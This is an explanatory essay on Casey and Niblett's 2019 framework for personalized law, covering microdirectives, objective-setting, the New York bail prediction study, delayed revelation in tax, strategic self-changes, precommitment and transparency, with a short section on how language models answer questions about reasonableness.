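# Casey and Niblett's "A Framework for the New Personalization of Law" (2019)

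## What do Casey and Niblett mean by the new personalization of law?

*A Framework for the New Personalization of Law* is an essay that the legal scholars Anthony J. Casey and Anthony Niblett published in the University of Chicago Law Review in 2019. It is about personalized law, whose commands, rights or penalties vary with facts about the individual they apply to. For example, a speed limit could rise with a driver's years of experience. Casey and Niblett think that anyone who wants to make such laws with data and algorithms has to answer two questions. The first is how lawmakers set the law's objective, including how much weight each competing aim gets. The second is how and when the law's content reaches the people who have to follow it. The first half of the essay discusses these questions, and the second half covers five practical difficulties that arise from them: the quality of the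 data, discrimination, human override of the algorithm, transparency, and the choice of who supplies the software.

Casey was then a professor at the University of Chicago Law School and Niblett an associate professor at the University of Toronto. Niblett disclosed in the essay's opening notes that he was also a cofounder of Blue J Legal, a start-up that applies machine learning to law. The disclosure is relevant because the essay takes a position on companies that might sell algorithms for making law. If a private supplier has reasons to hide how its algorithm works, Casey and Niblett want the state either to supply the software itself or to regulate the supplier, which is not an obviously self-serving position.

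The essay began as a talk, listed in the programme of the University of Chicago Law Review's *Symposium on Personalized Law* as the introductory lecture on 27 April 2018, before two days of papers on copyright, contracts, consumer disclosures, criminal procedure and other fields. Casey organized the event with the law review and three other scholars, Omri Ben-Shahar, Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz, who had all published proposals for personalizing some part of the law, so the framework came from inside the movement. The essay was meant to give scattered proposals some common questions, and Casey and Niblett warned that without them the projects risked being "ad hoc and unconnected". They do not argue for any particular personalized law.

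Casey and Niblett ask how the state should use data and algorithms to make its own law. They set aside personalization by companies, which some of the symposium's speakers discussed. Oren Bar-Gill, for instance, spoke about companies that use algorithms to charge different customers different prices, where the state has to decide whether to interfere. A legislature would be personalizing the law if it gave a driver her own speed limit, while an insurer that reprices her policy using a device that records how she brakes is personalizing a product. Casey and Niblett grant that the two subjects share many problems, including privacy and bias, and they expect the line between private arrangements and public law to blur.

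### Rules, standards and the cost of context

The essay starts from an old problem in legal theory about how much detail to put into a law and when. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, has its content fixed before people act (*ex ante*). A standard, such as "drive reasonably", is written in general terms, and a judge fills in its content after people act (*ex post*).

If making law cost nothing, Casey and Niblett say, an ideal law would take account of every relevant fact and no irrelevant ones. They use "contextualization" to mean making a law's outcome depend on more of the relevant facts about the situation or the person. Contextualization has costs, because lawmakers who write more context into a law in advance have to find out which facts matter and communicate the result to the public, and they may make mistakes. Lawmakers who leave the context out get a crude law that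 forbids some harmless conduct (overinclusive) and permits some harmful conduct (underinclusive).

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law*, illustrate the difficulty with drink-driving law. A single blood alcohol limit lets some people drive while badly impaired and stops others from driving when the same amount of alcohol barely affects them. A ban on driving when impairment makes it "unduly dangerous" would, in principle, match the law's purpose much better. But police and courts would then have to judge impairment case by case, without a fixed number to constrain them, and Endicott and Yeung think that would be worse than the crude limit.

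Much of the law, including negligence (the law on liability for carelessness), nevertheless leaves the details to a judge. A judge who looks back on an accident has an advantage over a legislator because she can see which facts mattered and has to settle only that case, while a legislator would have to think through every situation that might arise. But when the law took more context into account in this way, people traditionally had to act without knowing what it required of them. Judges also differ from one another. They may think an accident was more foreseeable than it was because it happened (hindsight bias), or decide according to their own view of the law's purpose.

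Casey and Niblett note that scholars disagree about what "rule" and "standard" mean, and even about whether timing separates them. In a public lecture at the University of Chicago in February 2017, according to the university's Becker Friedman Institute, Casey argued that no coherent principle unifies the distinction and that new lawmaking technology makes this more evident. The 2019 essay's argument does not depend on resolving the disagreement, because the trade-off between context and cost exists whichever labels one uses.

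### What is old and what is new

Casey and Niblett argue that personalization is as old as law, since every law takes some account of context, though the amount varies. Their main example is negligence. A court asks how a reasonable person would have acted in the same situation, and the answer depends heavily on which facts the court counts as part of that situation. In a driving case, it might count only the road and the weather, or also the driver's experience and eyesight. If the court counted every relevant fact, the law would be fully personalized, even without a computer.

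Courts do not go nearly that far, a point Casey and Niblett take from Ben-Shahar and Porat, who propose a "reasonable you" standard, a standard of care set for one individual. For Casey and Niblett, the new development is that the old aspiration is becoming affordable. Large collections of data and prediction algorithms make it cheaper to discover which facts about a person matter, and instant communication makes it cheaper to tell her what follows from them.

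Their earlier article *Self-Driving Contracts* (2017) explains this more fully for private agreements, and they say the account is essentially the same for public law. Prediction technology makes it easier to work out what should happen in each of a huge number of possible situations. Communication technology makes it easier to find the one instruction that applies now. They also include monitoring technology, which makes it easier to observe which situation has arisen and what people did in it. The 2019 essay emphasizes data processing and communication more than monitoring. But a law cannot adjust to a driver's record unless somebody keeps the record, so personalized law of this kind also requires surveillance.

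Robinson (2017), in *A Normative Evaluation of Algorithmic Law*, illustrates how far a law could move along this scale. He imagines a speed limit that depends on the hour of the day, three grades of weather, five types of road and three grades of driving history. That gives 24 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 1,080 situations, each with its own limit. Robinson says this law has the same form as one with five limits for five types of road and differs from it in degree, though he also thinks that fine enough tailoring eventually gives law a new character.

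Endicott and Yeung disagree more sharply. In their view, law orders social life through general rules, so a state that governed by commands computed for each person would have replaced law with management. They accept that personalization is a matter of degree, pointing out that a driving test is far more personalized than a minimum voting age, and they don't object in principle to a machine that scores driving tests. They object to calling the most extreme personalization an improved form of law. Casey and Niblett's two questions arise either way, since a state that managed people by individual command would still have to decide what the commands were for and how to deliver them. But whether its commands count as law matters for the state's legitimacy. Endicott and Yeung fear that such a state would no longer act on reasons it could show to the people it governs.

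### The microdirective

Casey and Niblett focus mostly on the far end of the scale, where the law uses microdirectives. A microdirective is a specific command for a particular person, which an algorithm derives from a law's general objective using data and sends to her when she needs it. Lawmakers enact only the objective, so the law looks like a standard in the statute book, but the command she receives looks like a rule.

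Eliot (2020), in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*, quotes an example from Casey and Niblett's earlier work. The legislature states its goals for traffic regulation. Machines convert these into a vast catalog of rules for different conditions, select the one that applies, and show it to the driver, perhaps on her dashboard. At 3:27 on a wet Tuesday afternoon, a driver with twelve years of experience might get a limit of 51.2 miles per hour. The limit changes with conditions, without any change to the legislation.

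In *Self-Driving Contracts*, Casey and Niblett describe a microdirective as turning an ex ante objective into a specific "ex post directive", which could be mistaken for a judge's ruling after the event. By "ex post" they mean after the parties sign the agreement. The directive comes once the relevant facts are known but before the person has to perform, so the driver sees 51.2 while she can still slow down.

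Casey and Niblett use road junctions as an existing example. A yield sign is like a standard. The driver has to judge whether an approaching car is near enough to give way to, and if the two collide, a court may have to decide whether she judged reasonably. A stop sign is what Casey and Niblett call "a clunky rule". It leaves her nothing to judge, but she must stop even at three in the morning on an empty road. An ordinary traffic light changes its command over time. A smart traffic light uses data on current conditions to choose the signal, so a lone car at night need not wait at an empty junction. Casey and Niblett mention traffic patterns, weather, the time of day and the proximity of other vehicles as inputs. Written out in full, the instructions would be a catalog of conditions that no driver could follow, but the driver sees only a red or green light.

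Across the sequence, the role of context shrinks and then grows again. The yield sign allows for as much context as the driver and the judge can take in, and the stop sign leaves out nearly all of it to give a clear command. The smart light restores the context and keeps the command clear, and this combination makes the microdirective attractive.

The smart traffic light is a slightly odd example of personalized law, though, because none of the inputs that Casey and Niblett list is a fact about the driver. A surgeon and a student who arrive at the same moment get the same light. Strictly, the light is contextualized but not personalized, whereas the 51.2 limit is both, because it depends on the driver's experience as well as the rain. Casey and Niblett use the words loosely; for them a personalized law is "just a law that is more contextualized" to the factors an individual faces. This does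 little harm to the account of costs, but it makes personalization look more familiar than it is. Being used to traffic lights does not make people used to laws that treat two drivers differently on the same road at the same time.

A microdirective is also only a command, which tells a person what to do but does not make her do it. Casey and Niblett had considered a version that enforces itself, in a passage that Eliot also quotes. In that version, the law's software determines that an operation would be negligent, and the equipment the surgeon needs switches itself off. They called this "far more dystopian". Later writers have not always distinguished the two ideas. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023), for example, credits Casey and Niblett with the term and discusses it together with automated enforcement.

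### What the 2019 essay added

Casey and Niblett had introduced the microdirective several years before the symposium. *The Death of Rules and Standards*, a working paper of November 2015 that appeared in the Indiana Law Journal in 2017, sets out the main argument. Lawmakers had always had to choose between the clarity of a rule and the flexibility of a standard, and the paper argues that microdirectives would make this choice unnecessary by offering both without the drawbacks of either. Casey and Niblett also predicted, in a line that Endicott and Yeung quote, that microdirectives "will become the dominant form of law".

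Casey and Niblett were more cautious in *Self-Driving Contracts*, where they acknowledged "some well-grounded skepticism" about whether legislatures would ever succeed in governing this way. They expected private contracts to adopt this approach first, partly because people are warier of constant monitoring by a government than by a company they deal with.

The 2019 essay depends much less on the forecast. Casey and Niblett now say they use the microdirective "for expository purposes", as an extreme case that makes the problems of personalization easy to see. A reader who doubts that dashboards will ever display speed limits like 51.2 can still use the framework, because even a legislature that wanted only a few limits for different classes of driver would need to know the purpose of the differences and how drivers would learn of them.

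Casey and Niblett also changed their view of what is difficult. In the earlier speed-limit example, the legislature "merely states its goal" and machines do the rest. By 2019 they considered stating the goal the hardest part, and they end the essay by predicting that personalized law will fail because people can't agree on what the law is for, rather than because of any shortage of data or technology.

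## Who sets the objective of a personalized law, and how?

Casey and Niblett emphasize stating the goal because lawmakers cannot otherwise know which facts about a person to use. A driver's eyesight is relevant to a speed limit meant to prevent crashes, but if the limit is meant to reduce pollution, the age of her engine matters instead. What counts as an error also depends on the goal, since Casey and Niblett define an error as an application of a law that does not achieve the law's objective. The claim that personalization makes law more accurate therefore means little until somebody says what the law is for.

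Lawmakers can usually avoid stating a law's objective. They can set a speed limit of 55 miles per hour without saying whether they want fewer accidents, quicker journeys or cleaner air, and they may not have a goal at all. If the law says "drive reasonably", the driver and the judge have to work out the objective. But an algorithm that turns data into commands needs a precise objective in its code before it can issue any. Casey and Niblett describe two ways for lawmakers to supply one, and a shortcut that might make doing so unnecessary.

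### Writing the weights into legislation

Most directly, the legislature can state the objective and let an algorithm work out each person's rule. Casey and Niblett warn that an algorithm that only minimized accidents would set every speed limit at zero. The lawmaker therefore has to put specific weights on travel speed, accidents, pollution, fuel and anything else she cares about. They expect administrative agencies to do more of this work than legislatures, but agencies would face the same problem.

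A simple calculation, which is not in their essay, shows what the weights do. Let the cost of driving one kilometer at a speed of v kilometers per hour be

C(v) = T/v + a·v²

Here T is the value of an hour of travel time, so T/v is the cost of the time that the kilometer takes. The second term is the expected cost of accidents, which rises with speed. The number a combines the driver's own accident risk with the weight that lawmakers give to accidents. Pollution and fuel are left out. The cost is lowest where −T/v² + 2av = 0, which gives a best speed of

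v* = (T/2a)^(1/3)

If T/2a is 1,000,000 for a driver, her limit should be 100. A driver with eight times her accident risk should get 50. Both numbers depend on facts about the drivers, so better data would improve them. If the lawmakers then decide that accidents matter twice as much as they had thought, the first limit falls to about 79 and the second to about 40, though neither driver has changed. If the lawmakers give no weight to time, T is zero and every driver's limit is zero.

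In this model, data can show that the second driver should go half as fast as the first, but not whether the two limits should be 100 and 50 or 79 and 40. Lawmakers must also choose how to set T. If they valued each driver's time at her hourly earnings, someone who earned eight times as much as an equally safe driver would get twice the speed limit. A legislature might well value everyone's hour equally instead, but it would have to decide, a choice it doesn't face with a uniform limit. The formula also assumes that lawmakers should add up costs and benefits, the welfarist outlook that Eidenmueller (2022), in *Why Personalized Law?*, considers the most natural fit for personalized law.

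### Algorithmic judging and the bail study

The second route is to give judges algorithms, or replace judges with algorithms, so that fewer decisions depend on irrelevant facts or on a judge's own aims. Casey and Niblett's main evidence that algorithms can do better is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2018).

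Bail suits an algorithm because the law asks the judge for a prediction. She has to decide whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, and guilt is not supposed to enter into it. Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 people whom police arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on facts available to the judge, such as the defendant's criminal record and current charge, but not race. It predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. (The study calls this "crime" for convenience, a detail that Casey and Niblett's summary leaves out.)

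Judges' decisions often did not match the predictions. They released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing people in order of predicted risk either cut failures to appear by about 25 percent with the same number in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42 percent with no more failures to appear.

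Any such comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if a judge had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so the two groups see similar defendants. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of risk. If those judges had been good at ranking risk, they would have jailed the riskiest of the people whom lenient judges let go. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13 percent of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 percent. If they had chosen by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an additional 6.3 percent.

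This comparison only involves jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released, so their behavior after release is known. The simulation behind the headline figures also releases people whom the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how these people would have behaved, using similar defendants who went free. The estimates could be wrong if judges had noticed something missing from the records, but the findings stayed broadly the same under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen.

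Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the judges might also have been pursuing other goals. They checked two, racial equity and the prevention of violent crime, and found that the algorithm could improve on the judges' record there too. An algorithm trained to predict violent crime instead of missed court dates could have cut murder, rape and robbery by 57.3 percent without increasing detention. This fits Casey and Niblett's argument, since the same defendants and records produce different decisions when someone changes the objective.

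The study is now old, and it was a simulation. It showed that a better ranking was available in the records, but not that courts with an algorithm would use it. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, reported that criminal justice systems already used algorithms widely. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reported that human decision-makers frequently override the recommendations. An override could add something the judge knows or bring back the bias that the algorithm was supposed to remove.

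Casey and Niblett think personalization can work for bail because lawmakers can state a measurable objective. That is harder in criminal sentencing, where people disagree about the purpose. Someone who believes in retribution wants to know how blameworthy the offender was, while someone who believes in deterrence wants to know how the sentence will affect future crime, and the two need different data. Human judges can each bring their own view of the purpose, which people tolerate up to a point. An algorithm's objective has to be set in advance, so judges can't supply their own unless the law lets them design the algorithm. Casey and Niblett don't regret this much, because they think judges who set their own objectives make the law less consistent and less accountable to voters. They expect conventional law to survive where lawmakers can't agree on a purpose, although they wonder whether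 a law with no identifiable purpose is legitimate.

### Copying past judgments

The shortcut is to predict what judges would decide, based on their past decisions, and make those predictions the law. Casey and Niblett's example is the line between employees and independent contractors. Lawmakers might struggle to say how much tax revenue, unemployment and fairness should each count in drawing it, and may find it easier to observe how judges have drawn it and copy them. This keeps the personalization judges already provide and makes it more consistent, but adds no new personalization.

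The bail study offers some support for this. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' own release decisions, and found that following its predictions worked much better than the judges' actual decisions. The judges' departures from their usual pattern were mostly noise. An algorithm that imitates judges can therefore outperform them, at least when someone has stated an objective for measuring both.

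Casey and Niblett list four limits of copying. It doesn't suit an area of law whose purpose changes over time. It removes the quirks of individual judges but preserves any bias that most of them share. It leaves few or no new cases from which the law could develop. And it needs plenty of old cases, so it won't work where people rarely go to court.

Casey and Niblett also raise a puzzle in a footnote. Suppose the algorithm finds that 60 percent of judges would hold a defendant liable. If the damages are, say, $100,000, a defendant who draws a judge at random would pay $60,000 on average. An algorithm that declares him liable makes him pay $100,000 for certain, which changes how careful people will be and what they will settle for. Making him pay 60 percent of the damages would keep the average the same, but courts don't normally hold people 60 percent liable. Casey and Niblett say this would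 be a dramatic change in doctrine, and they leave the puzzle unsolved. It suggests that the shortcut only postpones the question of objectives, since lawmakers would have to decide which feature of the old system to keep.

### Data and discrimination

Casey and Niblett treat the choice of data as part of the choice of objective. A law meant to reflect people's expectations might need surveys, and one meant to copy judges needs data on their decisions. A law meant to prevent some harm needs records of that harm, which can mislead. Figures on crimes committed by people on bail, for example, depend partly on whom the police watch and whom prosecutors charge. The government's need for data also raises privacy questions, including whether people must consent to the use of their data and whether the state should pay them for it.

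A personalized law can also eliminate the information it needs. Researchers could detect wrongful denials of bail only because some judges were more lenient than others. If one algorithm decided every case, that variation would disappear, and nobody would learn how the people it jailed would have behaved if released. Casey and Niblett suggest that the algorithm may need artificial randomization. For bail, this would presumably mean releasing some defendants at random, which would be difficult for a criminal court to accept.

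Predictions may also shift over time. Gillis (2024) points out in *Unstable Personalized Law* that personalized rules will be unstable if the scores behind them are. A driver's limit might then change because the model was updated, even though she drove exactly as before.

Casey and Niblett think algorithms could reduce discrimination or worsen it. An algorithm programmed in advance has no hindsight bias, and they expect a biased algorithm to be easier to correct than a biased judge. But the data may reflect old prejudices, and a seemingly neutral fact may stand in for race. They argue that if lawmakers care about both crime and inequality, both belong in the objective. They therefore reject the usual description of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, since an algorithm that reduces crime while worsening inequality is not simply "accurate".

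This is a useful correction, but it makes equality sound like one more goal to weigh against others. Some people think the state must not treat a person worse because of her race, whatever the benefits, and no weight on equality, however large, expresses that view. Casey and Niblett ask in their conclusion whether law should follow consequences or a more duty-based morality, but they don't pursue the question. Their confidence in auditing also needs qualifying. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, note that missing outcomes often make an algorithm's discrimination hard to measure, and they had to develop new statistical tools to measure it for bail.

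### Would disagreement stop personalized law?

Casey and Niblett conclude that lawmakers should compare personalization by data, personalization by human judges, and no personalization. Lawmakers should not reject personalization by data merely because it is imperfect, since it only has to achieve the law's purpose better than the next-best alternative. This comparison is possible for bail, but not for sentencing until people agree on what a better sentence is. Such disagreements are why Casey and Niblett predict that personalized law will fail.

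The prediction may be too strong. Legislatures pass laws all the time without agreeing on their purpose, because a majority is enough. Politicians can also bargain over weights, because they are numbers. If one party's weights give a limit of 100 and the other's give 79, they might settle on 90. But vague wording often makes compromise possible because each side can hope the courts will read it their way, and explicit weights would remove that hope.

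Klass (2022), in *Tailoring ex Machina*, makes a more fundamental objection to the assumption that lawmakers can specify goals and their relative weights in advance. He is criticizing Ben-Shahar and Porat's book *Personalized Law*, but Casey and Niblett share the assumption. He thinks it requires more foresight than lawmakers are likely to have, because people work out what they want partly by looking at ways of getting it, and good lawmakers revise or abandon goals as they go. Klass concludes that algorithmic lawmaking is incompatible with this kind of reasoning.

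That conclusion goes too far. A legislature could run the algorithm before enacting anything, see that its weights would limit a night nurse to 40 on the drive to work, and change the weights. The legislature would then be reasoning about ends and means together, and the algorithm would make this easier because it could show every driver's limit. But a trial run only helps with problems that somebody thinks to look for. In ordinary law, much of the revision comes later, from disputes that nobody foresaw, while Casey and Niblett say that an algorithm's objective "will be fixed once the program is initiated". Lawmakers could reopen the objective every few years, but Klass's objection would then become a practical worry about whether they would do so and how they would hear about the cases that had gone wrong.

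Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr that supports Klass's side. They argue that computation can't replace judgment where the law rests on values that people contest and keep renegotiating. They point to new cases, cases where even settled facts don't determine which side of the legal line a person is on, and cases that involve considerations that can't be measured on a common scale. The last kind is the hardest for Casey and Niblett, since a formula like the one for speed limits needs such a scale.

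Casey and Niblett anticipate part of this. They acknowledge that disagreement among judges about a law's purpose might be useful, because it allows for experiments and lets the law evolve. They reply that programmers could build random variation into an algorithm, though they suspect that people would dislike this more than the variation already accepted from judges. Random variation would help with the missing data on bail, but it would only produce more data about the objective that lawmakers already had. Disagreement among judges can change the objective itself, because a judge who takes a new view of what bail is for gives reasons that other judges can adopt.

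### Can a language model apply a vague standard?

When Casey and Niblett wrote, an algorithm for making law meant something like the bail predictor, which needs an exact target. A language model doesn't need one and would return a speed limit if someone gave it a driver's record, the weather and the words "drive reasonably". This seems to remove the need for a precise objective, as long as the model applies the standard sensibly.

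Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested how well models track ordinary people's sense of what is reasonable. They asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 25 questions, such as how long a police traffic stop should take, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people. The models generally answered within the human range. On construction delays, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the models' answers from people's.

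People and the models differed a lot on other questions. The median answer for how long the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them was 10 days among people and 90 days among the models. People thought a carmaker should spend 15 percent of its profits on extra safety features, while the models' answer was 5 percent. Patel and colleagues see signs that the models' answers favor government and companies, but they call this preliminary and did not design the questions to detect it. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as the notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, as if the law set a fixed rule rather than a flexible standard.

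So even a vague instruction produces a law with an objective. If a model decides how long detention may reasonably last, the law adopts whatever balance between liberty and enforcement the model learned in training, which no legislature chose. This resembles the old practice of leaving the objective to judges, except that judges differ from one another and a single model could decide every case the same way.

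The study can't show whether models would personalize well, because its questions contained no facts about individuals and the models had to answer with a bare number. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and how well the lower court's decision fit precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had in the earlier experiment. Whether that is a defect depends on what the judge is supposed to achieve, and Casey and Niblett might well prefer the model. But Posner and Saran also tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, so a legislature that wanted sympathy to count would have had to do more than instruct the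 model to consider it.

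## When and how do people learn what a personalized law requires?

A lawmaker with a precise objective still has to communicate the resulting commands to the people who must follow them. In this part of their framework, Casey and Niblett ask when and in what form the command reaches a person, and when the government commits to a particular application of the law, so that it can no longer change the outcome. With an ordinary speed limit, both happen before anyone drives, whereas with "drive reasonably" both happen in court, after the accident. They can also happen at different times. A government could fix its answer today and reveal it next year, or tell someone today what it thinks the law requires and later change its mind.

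### The trouble with judging afterwards

When a judge decides what a law requires only after people have acted, they can't be sure beforehand how to comply. Casey and Niblett add that this also gives the government room to misbehave. An official who decides what the law means after seeing who broke it can punish people he dislikes, or favor a group the law was never supposed to favor.

An algorithm can reduce the uncertainty by sending the command as soon as it has the relevant facts. Casey and Niblett say this will sometimes, but not always, be before the person has to act. The authorities know years ahead how experienced a driver is, and minutes ahead that it will rain, but no dashboard can warn the driver in time that a child will run into the road. The more personalized a law is, the more likely it is to depend on facts that arise only at the last moment.

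Precommitment guards against government misbehavior. Lawmakers adopt the algorithm before people act and bar anyone from changing its output afterwards. The algorithm can still respond to facts that arise after the law is in force, because the government has fixed how facts lead to commands but not the commands. This improves on an ordinary rule, which binds the government only by ignoring most of the facts. But precommitment protects people only from abuse that comes after the algorithm is adopted. A government that wanted to harass its opponents could build a proxy for them into the algorithm at the start, and precommitment would then make the abuse harder to correct.

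### Tax avoidance and the hidden rule

Under traditional law, a government that binds itself to a rule also has to announce it, which lets people plan around it. Casey and Niblett's main example of this problem is tax. Suppose, to use an example that is not theirs, that a tax authority wants to stop people from deducting vacations as business trips.

If a tax authority announces that a trip counts as business when it includes three meetings, people will schedule three short meetings in Hawaii to deduct a vacation. If it says instead that people may deduct "reasonable" business travel, three short meetings no longer guarantee the deduction, but an authority that is short of revenue can decide that a consultant's trips last year were unreasonable, even if the consultant acted in good faith.

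Delayed revelation falls between the two. On January 1 the authority fixes a secret formula for how much of each person's travel counts, based on her occupation, where her clients are and what she did on the trip. Someone who travels in June learns the result the following spring. She can't schedule just enough meetings because she doesn't know how many are enough. Nor can the authority tighten the formula after her trip, since it was fixed in January.

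Casey and Niblett credit the idea of delayed revelation to the legal scholar Saul Levmore, who explored it in 1999. The law works like a rule for the government and like a standard for the taxpayer. They call it a partial solution because the taxpayer is still uncertain. In June, the honest consultant knows no more than she would if the law just said "reasonable". They therefore recommend delayed revelation only where evasion is a bigger concern than uncertainty.

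The taxpayer would also need a way to check that the authority fixed the formula in January, and the essay doesn't provide one. The authority could lodge a sealed copy with a court, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code, which would expose any later change without revealing the formula. Keeping the formula secret would be harder, because an accounting firm that sees thousands of clients' results could reconstruct much of it within a few years. The authority could change the formula every year, but then honest taxpayers would learn less from experience.

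### Choosing the moment

Casey and Niblett list four moments at which a person could learn what a personalized law requires of her: as soon as the requirement is known, when it becomes relevant to her, when she asks, or after she has acted. They say the best choice depends mainly on whether people want to comply. Most drivers want to obey traffic lights that prevent accidents, so it makes sense to tell them before they act. Taxpayers have more reason to use early notice to get around the law.

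The choice among the three earlier moments seems to be mostly practical. Immediate notice suits decisions that take planning and rules based on facts that rarely change. A driver whose speed limit depends on the weather needs to learn the limit while she is driving. Notice on request suits occasional decisions, such as selling a business, where the owner wants an answer before she signs. All three require the authorities to have the evidence in time. Casey and Niblett therefore expect personalization to come first where the state can easily gather complex information, process it quickly and turn it into a simple message. They list tax among the likely fields, along with securities, workplace safety and several others, but tax is also their main example of a field where the message may have to come late.

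A personalized law can be clear to the person it governs but unclear to everyone else. Verstein, in *Privatizing Personalized Law* (2019), an essay from the same symposium, notes that people learn much of the law from one another. If Mary gets a ticket for driving at 66 miles per hour, Todd learns something about his own limit. Under personalized limits, he learns nothing from her ticket or from the cars that overtake him. He also can't predict what Mary may lawfully do, which matters if he wants to hire her to deliver a package. Verstein reports that soybean traders were caught off guard in 1989 when a major trader obtained an exemption from the normal trading limits and cornered the market. A dashboard that showed each of them his own limit would not have warned them about the exemption.

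### Changing oneself to get a better rule

Casey and Niblett acknowledge that people will sometimes change their own characteristics to take advantage of a personalized law. They add that this can be good, for instance if the law rewards safer drivers with open lanes or green lights. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers (2021), in *To Thine Own Self Be True?*, think such changes will limit how personalized law can be.

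Barry and colleagues imagine a machine that decides which treatment each patient gets, adapting an example from Casey and Niblett's earlier work. If the machine reserves the better kind of artificial hip for people with active lives, patients who hate hiking will go hiking to create the right record, which economists call false signaling. Another patient might take a ski trip to make her hip worse and get her operation sooner. This is moral hazard, because she changes the trait itself and not just its appearance. Both problems exist under ordinary law, but a personalized law attaches different treatment to finer differences between people, so a small change in how someone is classified can bring a larger reward. They concede that better data may also make faking harder, so the total amount of faking could rise or fall.

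Casey and Niblett's example of pollution control shows how personalization can leave society worse off. A company can build either of two factories, which pollute equally. The first costs $1 million to build and $300,000 to clean up. The second costs $1.1 million to build and $900,000 to clean up. Cleaning up either one is worth $500,000 to society. A personalized law orders the cleanup only where the benefit exceeds the cost, so it applies to the first factory and exempts the second. A company that knows this would pay $1.3 million for the first factory and $1.1 million for the second, so it builds the second. Society then bears the $1.1 million and $500,000 worth of pollution, or $1.6 million in all. If the law made every factory clean up, the second factory would cost the company $2 million, so it would build the first, at a total cost to society of $1.3 million. The personalized law gives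 the right result for any factory that already exists, but it costs society $300,000 by changing which factory the company builds.

Hiding the algorithm would only partly help. Barry and colleagues note that people with access to the system might work out how it decides by testing it with many hypothetical cases. This is a problem for disclosure on request, because a tax app that answered every question would gradually reveal the formula that delayed revelation is supposed to hide. People will also act on weak guesses if the reward is large enough. Even honest people may waste effort. A keen rock climber who would have received the better joint anyway might buy a fitness tracker and enter a marathon to make sure the system has a record of their activity.

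These problems depend on which facts the law uses. A good driving record is a fairly safe choice because the main way to get one is to drive well, though Feldman, Lobel and Aronson (2025), in *The Behavioral Challenges of Trust-Based Regulation*, warn that the predictive power of past behavior varies with context. Skill is riskier because people have less reason to acquire it if it brings a stricter standard of care, as Ben-Shahar and Porat (2021) acknowledge in *Manipulation*, a chapter of their book. People cannot change their age, but using fixed traits brings back the worries about discrimination. So lawmakers may have to leave out a fact, even one that predicts harm well, because of how people would respond to its use. Barry and colleagues expect personalized law to be useful, but less finely tailored than its supporters hope, and they do not conclude that uniform law is generally better.

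### Can the government really bind itself?

Precommitment achieves little if officials can override the algorithm whenever they like. Casey and Niblett would let people intervene when an error is obvious, like the absurd mistakes that image-recognition programs sometimes make. They are much more wary of intervention when a result merely looks odd, because algorithms are valuable partly for finding connections people miss, and an official who corrected every surprising result would lose that benefit. They want to keep human intervention to a minimum when the aim is precommitment or the removal of human bias.

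This follows from their argument, but it is hard on a person whose case the algorithm gets wrong in a less obvious way. The law could let officials override the algorithm only in her favor. That would prevent them from using the power to punish their enemies, though they could still use it to spare their friends.

A ban on overrides would not solve the instability problem that Gillis raises. In her example, small changes to a credit-risk model's training data can give a borrower a different score, even though its overall accuracy stays stable. The government could therefore refuse every request for an override and still alter someone's legal position by retraining the model. If several models were equally accurate, officials could choose the one that was worst for an opponent and truthfully say it was as accurate as the others.

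To make a real precommitment, the government would therefore have to fix a version of the model and judge each act by the version in force at the time. A frozen model can't learn from new data, so lawmakers would probably want to update it on a published schedule. The schedule would stop officials from timing a change to hurt someone. Some arbitrariness would remain, because an equally good model might have given a driver a speed limit of 55 instead of 51. A uniform limit is also somewhat arbitrary, but every driver on the road shares it.

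### What should the public be able to see?

Some critics say that lawmakers should not rely on algorithms whose reasoning nobody can follow. Casey and Niblett think this holds algorithms to a standard that judges don't meet. They call the human brain "even more of a black box" than a machine-learning program. A judge's written opinion may justify a decision she made for other reasons, and trial judges make many rulings without a written opinion. Casey and Niblett would have the government disclose the human choices behind the algorithm: its objective, how lawmakers arrived at it, and how programmers pursued it and selected the data. The government would also disclose how the algorithm has performed in audits.

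This would help a voter judge the law as a whole, but it might not help someone who thinks the law got her own case wrong. Barry and colleagues describe what happened when the Arkansas Department of Human Services tried to allocate care by algorithm. People who were losing care sued and won. During the case, their lawyer asked the president of the organization that designed the software to apply it to one of the plaintiffs. In doing so, he realized the calculation was wrong, and the state agreed to restore that plaintiff's earlier level of care. An audit of average performance could easily have missed the mistake. People therefore need to see the facts the algorithm used about them and have some way to rerun the calculation. Casey and Niblett could accept this addition, since it doesn't require anyone to explain the machine's reasoning.

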